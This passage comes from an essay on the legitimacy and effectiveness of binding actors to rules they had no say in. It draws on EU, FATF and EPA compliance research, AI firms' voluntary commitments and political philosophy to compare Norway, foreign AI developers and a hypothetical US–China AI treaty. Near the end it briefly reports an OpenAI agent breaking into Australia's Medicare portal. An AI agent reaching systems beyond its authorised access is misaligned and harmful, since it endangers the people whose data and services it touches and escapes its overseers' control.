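This is good evidence that other things matter more than having voted, but weaker evidence that voting doesn't matter at all. New members could vote on new laws as soon as they joined, and the infringement figures mix those laws with the ones they inherited. Selection is a problem here too. The countries that joined in 2004 had to show that they could apply EU law before the EU let them in, so a candidate that refused would not appear in the data.

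Researchers disagree about how far practice changed. Ademmer (2018), in *Capitalist diversity and compliance*, summarises research finding that the Central and Eastern European members were good at writing EU law into their statutes but much worse at carrying it out. In 2008, Gerda Falkner and Oliver Treib found this pattern, which they called a "world of dead letters", in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia. These countries had laws applying the directives on working time and equal treatment, but their courts, inspectors and unions were often too weak to make employers follow them.

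Börzel and Sedelmeier reject the idea that good paperwork explains the newcomers' record, and their data include cases where a country applied a law wrongly. But they acknowledge that the Commission relies heavily on complaints from citizens, businesses and campaign groups to find such cases. A country where few people complain will therefore appear to comply more than it does. AI regulators that rely on developers and their customers to report problems have a similar weakness.

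### Countries on the Financial Action Task Force's lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, so most of them follow rules they had no vote on. The FATF publishes lists of countries whose laws fall short, but it can't fine anyone.

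In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argues that these lists work through banks and investors, which may withhold money from countries that look risky. She found that listed countries were more likely to make financing terrorism a crime in the way the FATF requires, and that the effect was stronger in those more dependent on international finance. Thailand, one of her cases, passed the required laws in early 2013, a year after the FATF moved it to a harsher list, and came off the list that June.

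Her study shows that pressure can change the laws of countries that had no vote on the standards, but it doesn't compare them with similar countries that had one. A few FATF members, which did have a vote, have also been listed for failing to meet the standards, including Iceland in 2019, Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023.

The size of the effect is hard to judge because the FATF lists countries with weak laws, which have the most room to improve. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) also casts doubt on the role of markets, though it was a preliminary draft. A list could still work in another way, for instance by embarrassing a government or giving its finance ministry an argument for reform.

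Countries also found it easier to change their laws than to enforce them. In a 2022 review, the FATF reported that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and procedures, up from 36% ten years earlier, but that many still struggled to take effective action against money laundering. A regulator that could list AI developers might likewise get many new safety frameworks quickly, and would then have to find out whether developers were following them.

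### American rules negotiated with industry

In the 1980s, American agencies began negotiating some regulations with companies and campaigners before publishing them. The agency formed a committee with a seat for each main interest and tried to get everyone to agree on a draft. Any member could block agreement, but the agency kept the final decision. Supporters expected fewer lawsuits, because people would have little reason to challenge a rule they had helped to write.

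In *Assessing Consensus* (1997), the law professor Cary Coglianese found that six of the 12 rules the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had completed after negotiation ended up in court, compared with 26% of the EPA's significant rules as a whole. He also found that negotiation had saved little time.

In *Assessing the Assessors* (2000), Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped to develop negotiated rulemaking, disputed Coglianese's count. He argued that it included rules on which the committee never fully agreed or where the EPA had departed from the agreement, and that some of the lawsuits concerned minor points or were later dropped. Coglianese replied that lawsuits against ordinary rules also often end in settlement or withdrawal, so removing the weak cases only from the negotiated rules would make the comparison unfair.

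Coglianese has the better argument on method, but twelve rules can't support a strong conclusion. If negotiated rules had the same 26% chance of a lawsuit as the others, six or more of the twelve would end up in court about 6% of the time. The data are therefore poor evidence that negotiation causes lawsuits, but better evidence that it doesn't prevent them, particularly because the law encouraged agencies to negotiate where agreement looked likely, which should have made lawsuits over negotiated rules less common.

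Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of compliance. A company can sue over a rule and follow it carefully while the case continues, or never sue and quietly break it. And the companies under ordinary EPA rules had some say, because American agencies normally have to publish a draft and consider comments. Coglianese is therefore comparing being consulted on a rule with helping to negotiate it, and AI regulators face roughly the same choice.

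### How well AI developers keep their own promises

When a company writes its own safety rule, or voluntarily agrees on one with a government, it has about as much say as it could want. If having a say were enough to secure compliance, companies should follow these rules very well.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards, using only what each company had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

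The scores measure how far an outsider can confirm that a company kept its promise. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights well but not described how, since publishing the details could help thieves. A company could also score well by describing practices it doesn't follow.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and four more joined them later. By the end of 2025, 12 had published one, according to METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. xAI published a draft in February and said it would release a revised version within three months. It missed this self-imposed deadline and published the new version in August.

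Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Some companies had therefore kept their promise to publish a framework by publishing one that committed them to very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect this when the parties choose the depth of their own obligations. A company can also remain compliant by removing a promise that has become difficult to keep, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

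These results are more worrying because the companies had signed willingly and had helped to choose what they were promising. Both factors should have raised their scores, so companies that had refused to sign would probably have done worse on the same measures.

This is good evidence that having a say in the rules isn't enough to secure compliance. It can't show whether a say is necessary, because that would require a comparison with developers subject to similar rules they had no say in. The EU AI Act may eventually provide that comparison. Some of the AI Office's information requests in August 2026 went to companies that seemed to be falling short, but nobody has published how many companies were complying, so there is no compliance rate to compare with the White House scores. Even if there were one, a higher rate in Europe could be due solely to the Act's fines, which the White House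 promises didn't carry.

### How large the effect could be

The 14-point estimate from Brown is the only one here that separates the effect of having a vote from that of being the sort of person who votes for the rule. It is probably close to an upper limit for regulation, because the effect came from people who wanted the rule, in a game where each player's best choice depended on the others. People who opposed the rule showed no effect at first, and the task where everyone worked for themselves showed none at all. Among states, any effect is too small to distinguish from differences in administration and wealth, at least once a state has accepted a rule. The clearest sign of an effect is the EEA backlog, where countries without a vote adopt new rules late.

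A developer with a vote on a rule can use that vote to weaken it, which is the danger of capture discussed earlier. A 14-point gain in compliance would be worth having if it had no drawbacks, but if the rule became much weaker, people could easily end up less safe.

None of these studies looked at a frontier developer deciding whether to run an expensive test that no outsider would know about. Nor did any cover rules that could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, or rules that change every few months as models improve. The lawsuits and scoreboards are public records, but the most important violations in AI would happen inside a company's own computers.

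A better experiment would be hard to run because there are so few developers. Suppose a regulator gave six of them a vote on a rule and left six without one, and the vote had as large an effect as it had on the Brown students who supported the fine. About five of the six with a vote would comply, and three or four of the six without. A difference of one or two companies could easily be due to chance. Regulators would learn more by inspecting each developer closely and asking those that broke a rule whether they had thought it unfair, too expensive or unlikely to be enforced.

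## When rule without a say is legitimate

Norway passes almost all of its EU directives into law on time, but that doesn't settle whether the EU has a right to make law for Norway. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) describes a right to rule as having two parts. The institution is morally justified in making rules and trying to get people to follow them, and those people have a reason to comply that doesn't depend on whether they like a particular rule. Someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has this kind of reason to follow its parking rule, even if they dislike it.

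Philosophers disagree about where such a right comes from. Three cases help compare their answers: Norway under EU law, a Californian developer under the EU AI Act, and Brazil as a non-member of a treaty like the one MIRI drafted. Under that treaty, the United States and China would limit training runs everywhere, deny chips to outsiders and allow members to bomb data centres.

### Agreeing once to rules nobody has written yet

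John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. He held that anyone who joins a political community agrees to accept its majority's later decisions, because a community that needed everyone's agreement each time could hardly act. But in his view people have no right to destroy themselves, so their consent can't give a legislature arbitrary power over their lives.

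Locke's account fits dynamic adoption well. When Norway's parliament approved the EEA Agreement in October 1992, by 130 votes to 35, more than the three-quarters the constitution required, it agreed to a procedure for adopting the laws of the single market. A law on AI products plausibly falls within that, although hardly anyone was thinking about chatbots in 1992. Similarly, an employee who agrees to follow instructions at work agrees to instructions about software not yet invented. An EU law on how Norway's church chooses its bishops would fall outside what parliament agreed to. Norway also has to agree to each new act in the Joint Committee, so the EU doesn't rely on the 1992 vote alone.

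Buchanan and Keohane doubt that general consent can extend this far. They argue that even in a democracy, officials decide so many things voters never considered that the public has only nominal control, and that an international body puts more steps between voters and decisions. The connection also weakens over time. For example, nobody in Norway under 50 was old enough to vote in the 1994 referendum on joining the EU.

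Locke also thought that people could consent tacitly, for instance by owning land in a country or travelling on its roads. If that were enough, the Californian developer would consent to the AI Act by selling to a firm in Lyon. The philosopher A. John Simmons, who agrees with Locke that political power needs consent, argues in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) that such conduct usually doesn't count. Silence or inaction is a sign of consent only if people know they are being asked for it, have a reasonable chance and an easy way to object, and wouldn't suffer terribly for objecting. Most citizens have never had such a choice, so Simmons concludes that most have no general duty to obey their governments.

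The developer meets these conditions for consent more clearly than an ordinary citizen does. Its lawyers have read the Act, and it must appoint a representative in the EU before it starts selling there. It is harder to say whether what it would lose by refusing invalidates its consent.

### Offers, threats and costly refusals

In *Coercion* (1969), Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with the normal and expected course of events. A threat makes people who refuse worse off than they would be in that course of events, while an offer makes people who accept better off. "Expected" can mean what usually happens or what morality requires. If an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip a beating in exchange for some task, the proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is that the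 owner never beat anyone. Nozick thought that when the two conflict, the relevant comparison is usually with the course of events that the person facing the choice would prefer, so he counted this proposal as a threat.

A proposal isn't a threat just because refusing it would do someone great harm. A patient who will die without an operation can still consent to it, because the surgeon didn't cause the illness. This weakens one step in Buchanan and Keohane's argument, that a weak democracy's membership of the WTO is "hardly voluntary" because it would lose so much by staying out. It also matters whether the other members caused that loss, and whether they had a right to.

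Powerful states sometimes make it worse for weaker ones to refuse their rules. Buchanan and Keohane cite Richard Steinberg's research on the 1986–1994 trade talks that set up the WTO. When the talks ended, the United States and the European Community left the old trade agreement and joined the new one. A poor country that rejected the new terms, including patent rules that many had resisted, would therefore have lost guarantees it already had, which looks like a threat by Nozick's test.

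The EEA was an offer when Norway accepted it, because Norway could have kept its 1973 free trade agreement with the Community. The possibility of suspension if Norway refuses a later law is closer to a threat, but Norway agreed to that consequence in advance, so it is part of the expected course of events.

Developers that entered the European market after the AI Act became law also received an offer, since nobody owes them access to European customers. For developers already selling there, the Act is a threat compared with how things were. They resemble the addict in another of Nozick's examples, whose regular dealer suddenly refuses to sell to him unless he beats someone up. Being a threat doesn't make the Act wrong, because a law against theft also threatens thieves. But the EU can't justify the Act to these companies by pointing to their consent, and must justify it some other way.

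Refusing to sell Brazil chips it has never bought would withhold a benefit. Refusing to keep selling chips that its companies already rely on is more like the dealer's demand. An airstrike is a threat whichever comparison is used.

### Owing a share of the burden

H. L. A. Hart suggested one ground for binding people to rules they had no say in, in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). On his account, people who limit their own freedom by following shared rules have a right to expect the same from others who benefit, even if those others never promised anything. John Rawls later developed this into a duty of fair play, which applies only if the scheme is just and the person has accepted its benefits.

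Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a story about a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system. Each resident spends a day playing records and telling stories for the others. One resident has enjoyed listening from his window when his own day comes. Nozick denied that this resident owes his neighbours a day's work. If he did, any group could put people in its debt by doing them favours they hadn't asked for.

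Rawls's second condition deals with part of this objection, because overhearing a broadcast isn't the same as accepting it. In the 1980s, the philosopher George Klosko went further, arguing that some goods, such as defence against attack, are so important to everyone that people can owe a share of the cost without having asked for them. Protection from a catastrophe would be a strong candidate.

Norway can't make Nozick's complaint, because it sought access to the single market and has worked to keep it. Fair play can also partly justify the AI Act. If careful developers pay for tests that keep the public willing to use AI, a developer that skips the tests benefits without sharing the expense. Brazil would benefit if the treaty prevented a disaster, but the treaty would fail Rawls's first condition, because its two leaders could veto inspections of themselves and Brazil could not.

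The principle of fair play can explain why a rule-taker such as Norway should carry a share of the burden, but not why others should decide how large that share is. Hart's reasoning seems to imply that someone who contributes like a member should have the same say in the rules as members.

### Authority as a service

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that a party has authority over others if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by relying on their own judgement. For example, a walker who wants to reach a hut in fog should follow the guide, even where the path looks wrong. Raz's defence of authority does not mention votes. He made an exception for matters where it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well, such as whom to marry.

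On Raz's view, authority varies from person to person. He suggested that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. A frontier developer could claim to be in the same position, since it knows its models far better than the AI Office does.

The reply is that good judgement takes more than knowledge. A company whose competitor is about to launch has a motive to read an ambiguous test as good news. Raz also thought that authorities could help people to coordinate, and developers have a problem of exactly this sort. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe it in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose ten developers could each release a similar dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

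1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A regulator that decided for all ten, and was no wiser than any one of them, would make the mistake only 10% of the time. The developers' own wish to avoid a disaster therefore gives them a reason to accept a common decision. (It also means that a regulator will sometimes hold back a model that was safe.)

Expert disagreement about AI risk creates a harder problem. To apply Raz's test, a rule-taker has to know whether the regulator's judgement is better than its own, and it can't check this when specialists put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from negligible to more than one in ten. This problem is much worse for some rules than for others. Reporting incidents is a small burden and is useful whether the risk is large or small, while a ban on large training runs is justified only if the risk is serious. The same regulator could therefore have authority to require the reports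 but not to impose the ban.

### Votes for those a decision affects or coerces

All of these theories allow people to live under a rule they had no part in making. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) starts from the idea that democracies give people a vote because decisions affect their interests. But national borders match those interests badly. Goodin adds that nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until it has been made, and the outcome depends on who votes. The only way out of this circle is to include everyone any possible decision might affect, which means giving nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything. He knew this was impractical, and one of his alternatives is to make a community compensate the outsiders it harms.

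Nozick had already raised an objection to Goodin's principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. If four men propose to a woman, her choice affects all of them deeply, but none of them should have a vote, because she has the right to decide whom she marries. Nobody has a similar right to expose strangers to a catastrophe, so Goodin's principle is stronger for decisions about dangerous models than for private choices.

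The philosopher Thomas Christiano thinks equal votes are fair only among people with roughly equal stakes. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Lefkowitz (2016) argues that if a global body gave equal votes to people with very unequal stakes, its laws would be illegitimate by Christiano's own standard. A system of agreements between states can avoid this problem, because a state that has a lot to lose can decline to join. It would lose that freedom under a treaty that claimed to cover non-members.

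Arash Abizadeh argues more narrowly in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) that a government owes a democratic justification, including a part in the decision, to everyone it coerces. He concludes that foreigners should have a say in a country's border controls, because guarded borders coerce them. David Miller replied that coercion forces someone into a particular course of action, while a border guard only prevents people from doing one thing and leaves them many other options. Abizadeh answered that a law backed by force subjects people to someone else's will even if they have other options.

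If Miller is right, a condition on entering the European market isn't coercion either. If Abizadeh is right, the EU owes the people behind a foreign developer a justification. On both views Brazil has by far the strongest complaint, because a bomb leaves no other option.

### Whether the EU dominates Norway

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that people are unfree whenever someone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Pettit's remedy is to put checks on the power. In *The globalized republican ideal* (2016), he applies this to whole peoples, which he says should be free from domination by other states, international agencies and multinational companies.

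The Norwegian political scientist Erik Eriksen has used the idea of domination to criticise his own country's position, partly in work with his colleague John Erik Fossum. In *Political differentiation and the problem of dominance*, Eriksen (2018) thinks that people are free only if they are protected from arbitrary interference and also have institutions through which they help to make their laws. He reports that Norway had adopted 11,013 EU measures since 1994 and rejected none, without having a vote on any of them. (The count presumably ignores the postal directive because Norway's refusal didn't last.) He adds that Norway can't bargain fairly, since the EU could end the arrangement with negligible harm to itself.

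Norway's arrangement can be defended on the grounds that Norwegians chose it and can leave with twelve months' notice. Eriksen accepts the first point. University of Oslo's *Democracy lost for EU non-members* quotes him as saying that EU dominance was "not imposed on them from the outside". But he calls the arrangement a trap. In *You'll hate it*, Eriksen (2017) explains that public opinion rules out joining the EU and the value of the market rules out leaving the EEA. He also denies that choosing the arrangement makes it acceptable. Following Kant, he holds that people may limit their freedom only for the sake of freedom, so in his view Norwegians harmed themselves by giving up political control for economic gain.

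That principle seems too strong, because it would condemn almost any treaty in which a country gives up some control in return for prosperity. A better answer to Eriksen is that Norway could have had a vote. The EU has been willing to admit it as a member, and Norwegians said no in two referendums. Someone who declines a seat has a weaker complaint than someone whom the others shut out. (The complaint is stronger for younger Norwegians, who have declined nothing.)

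Eriksen's point about bargaining also looks weaker than it did in 2018, since Norway has become the EU's largest supplier of gas. Norwegians have given up helping to write their laws, which is a serious loss. But by Pettit's narrower definition the EU can't interfere at will, because the Joint Committee, the slow suspension procedure and the separate court all restrain it.

### Tests for institutions that can't be democratic

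Buchanan and Keohane wanted a standard for bodies such as the WTO and the Security Council. They reject a rule that every state must consent, because it would give tyrannies a veto. They also reject worldwide democracy as a requirement, since there is no global public to vote and no global structure to count the votes. In their own standard, democratic states must go on consenting to the institution, and it should pass three tests:

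- It doesn't persist in violating basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better.
- Its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and goals. The UN programme that let Iraq sell oil to buy food in the 1990s did badly here, because more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

They treat the tests as a matter of degree, so the more fully an institution passes them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Outsiders often can't tell whether it passes, so it must also explain its policies in public and release the information critics need. If it refuses, people can infer that something is wrong, as a buyer can when a used-car dealer won't let a mechanic inspect the car. The institution must also let people challenge whom it answers to. They point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to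 its biggest donors.

*The politics of legitimacy* (2010), a critique of this standard, opens with the problem that prompted it, a growing gap between the power of international institutions and the justification for that power. Publicity probably cannot close the gap, because a rule-taker could read every document, make every argument and still lose every time. Nobody elects the campaign groups that are supposed to do the checking, either. Buchanan and Keohane can reply that their standard is provisional and that nothing more democratic is available worldwide. That reply works well for the WTO but is less convincing for Norway, which could get a vote by joining the EU.

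The AI Act does fairly well on these tests, although Buchanan and Keohane didn't write them for a regional law with effects abroad. The EU consulted widely on the Code of Practice, and courts can review its fines. The treaty does badly, because Brazil hasn't agreed to any of it and the two governments that run it would control any change to its terms.

| View | Norway under EU law | Californian developer under the AI Act | Brazil outside a US–China treaty |
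|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Mostly legitimate: parliament accepted the procedure, and Norway agrees to each act | Legitimate for developers that entered later; needs another ground for those already there | Illegitimate: Brazil agreed to nothing |
| Fair play | Legitimate burden, but no reason to deny a vote | Legitimate if competitors carry the same burden | Illegitimate: the leaders exempt themselves from some checks |
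| Service | Legitimate where common rules work better than separate ones | Legitimate where competition distorts the developer's judgement | Depends on how large the risk is |
| Say for those affected | Illegitimate: Norwegians live under the laws without a vote | The company's claim is weak; people outside the EU have a better one | Illegitimate: Brazilians bear both the risk and the limits |
| Say for those coerced | Doubtful: Norway can leave, but individuals must obey | Its people are owed reasons, if market conditions coerce at all | Illegitimate: members may use force |
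| Freedom from domination | Acceptable for Pettit, because of the checks; not for Eriksen | Legitimate: courts check the regulator | Illegitimate: nobody outside the Council can check it |
| Buchanan and Keohane | Mostly legitimate: a democracy keeps consenting | Probably legitimate: public reasons, consultation and appeals | Illegitimate, unless an emergency excuses it |

### Companies, peoples and the public at risk

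A people's claim to govern itself rests partly on how hard it is for its members to leave their country. Most Norwegians will spend their lives in Norway, and its laws shape their schooling, work and old age. A company, by contrast, is a legal device people set up for particular purposes. Its shareholders can quickly sell their shares, and its engineers can work for someone else.

The best argument for giving a company more standing comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that a company can form judgements and act on them in a way its individual members don't, so it is fair to hold the company itself responsible. If the EU can blame a company, it should presumably have to listen to that company. But List and Pettit also hold that a group should have only the rights that serve individual people. That supports a right to see the evidence, answer it and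 appeal against a fine, but not a right to vote, since the vote would in practice belong to whoever controlled the most shares.

Companies can still take part without such a right. Pettit notes in *International Representation by State-independent Bodies* that multinationals, trade unions, cities and religious groups often play a role in international organisations.

Sometimes a company's interests are hard to separate from those of a country's people. If an AI treaty ruined Taiwan's chip industry, Taiwanese people who had never owned a share would lose their livelihoods. They would have a strong claim to a say in the treaty, but that claim would be theirs rather than the chip makers', and their government would represent them better than the companies' boards would.

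The public at risk from a model has a stronger claim than its developer on nearly every view. Without regulation, a developer can expose millions of people to danger whenever it likes, the kind of unchecked power that worries Pettit. A rule that binds the developer without its agreement can therefore leave people freer overall. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, makes a related point about what people will accept. Companies that write rules with public effects may add appeals and expert panels, but "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship". Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove posts, can make those decisions less arbitrary, but that doesn't explain why Meta should have the power to make them.

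Much of the public at risk from AI lives outside the jurisdictions that regulate its developers. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Australians had no vote on the American rules, or the lack of them, under which OpenAI ran its tests. The EU and the United States together have about a tenth of the world's population, so even if both had perfectly democratic AI laws, the other nine-tenths would have no vote on how well those laws protected them from a worldwide disaster.

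Giving these people a say wouldn't necessarily produce stricter rules. Someone with an untreatable disease may want faster progress and accept more risk than a healthy person would. Their claim is to help decide how much risk to accept for faster progress, so regulators can't satisfy it merely by being cautious on everyone's behalf.

### Costs without influence in developing countries

Developing countries complain that they pay to follow rules that rich countries wrote for themselves. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes their governments and citizens as consumers of AI whose production is centralised in the global North. *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, from the South African research institute SAIIA, cites research finding that these states can pass data protection laws and adopt AI strategies, but the models, infrastructure and standards stay under outside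 control. SAIIA defines sovereignty as "the capacity to choose your dependencies".

That capacity may be shrinking. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *The politics of inevitability* points to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition covering chips, computing power and critical minerals, whose membership depends on political alignment. China offered an alternative in July 2026, when Xi Jinping presented a new cooperation body aimed at the global South. A government that can choose between the two has some bargaining power, but it may still have to accept terms that someone else wrote.

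In 1999, the economists Michael Finger and Philip Schuler estimated that carrying out just a few WTO agreements, on subjects such as customs and patents, could cost many of the poorest countries a year's development budget. AI rules could have a similar effect. Suppose a coalition banned companies from publishing the weights of capable models. A Kenyan clinic that would have run one on its own computers would have to pay an American supplier instead, even though nobody in Kenya had trained a dangerous model.

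Poor countries often gain from AI safety rules they had no part in making, since rules that make a model safer in Berlin usually make it safer in Nairobi, and the EU pays for the enforcement. The argument from fair play could then justify asking Kenya for something in return, but a fair share would reflect Kenya's means and how little of the danger it causes. The Montreal Protocol's fund and grace period for developing countries were an attempt to set shares this way.

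Money wouldn't remove the complaint altogether. *Global Justice in a Globalizing World* argues that the world's institutions together coerce everyone, and so must ensure everyone can get basics such as food, education and health care. A coalition could give Kenya all of that and never ask what Kenyans thought of its rules. A seat may not help much by itself either. The World Internet Conference lists differences in governments' capacity to regulate as an obstacle to cooperation, and a government with no specialists will find it hard to use a vote on how to test a model. A coalition that took the complaint seriously would both provide the seat and pay for the specialists.

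### How far an emergency can replace consent

None of these views clearly supports binding Brazil, so defenders of the treaty have to argue that the danger justifies binding it anyway. Locke offers them a good starting point. He based government on consent, but he also thought that anyone may restrain a person who threatens the lives of others. A man who stores explosives in a block of flats can't object that he never voted for the fire code. If a training run in Brazil really could kill people everywhere, Brazil's refusal to agree would be a poor reason to let it go ahead.

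This argument justifies only stopping the danger. It would let other countries forbid a training run, but not decide how Brazil uses safe models, take a share of its profits, or permanently exclude it from the decisions. Forethought's project would go well beyond prevention by cutting off all AI-related trade with a country that lost its good standing.

Nozick added two conditions in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He argued that society may ban people with epilepsy from driving for the sake of safety, even though most of them would never have caused an accident, but that it must compensate those it disadvantages, for instance by paying for taxis. He also thought that people may resist punishment under a procedure that nobody has shown to be reliable and fair. Under these conditions, a coalition that stopped Brazil from training large models would owe it cheap access to safe ones and would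 have to let it examine the evidence before any attack.

The hardest part is deciding how likely the disaster must be. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths. A one-in-a-million chance still means 8,000, more than most wars cause in a year. Someone who only multiplied probabilities by deaths could therefore declare an emergency on almost no evidence. The coalition must also meet a minimum standard of evidence, and outsiders must be able to check that it has. Intelligence that the coalition refuses to show anyone would not meet that standard, because outsiders can't verify it, just as buyers can't verify what a used-car dealer tells them.

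Buchanan and Keohane allow an institution to fail one or two of their tests in extraordinary circumstances. There must be no feasible alternative, life without the institution must be bad enough, and the institution must be able and willing to correct its failings. MIRI's treaty could meet the second condition if MIRI is right about the danger. The first is harder to meet because a larger council could impose the same limits, and so is the third, because only the two governments with a veto could change the treaty.

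Emergency rules also tend to last. States still have to follow the Security Council's 2001 resolution on terrorist financing. An AI coalition could guard against this by letting its limits expire after two years unless most of the states they bound, including those outside the coalition, voted to renew them. The limits would then rest partly on consent, though a government that planned a dangerous project could vote against renewal and wait for the limits to expire.
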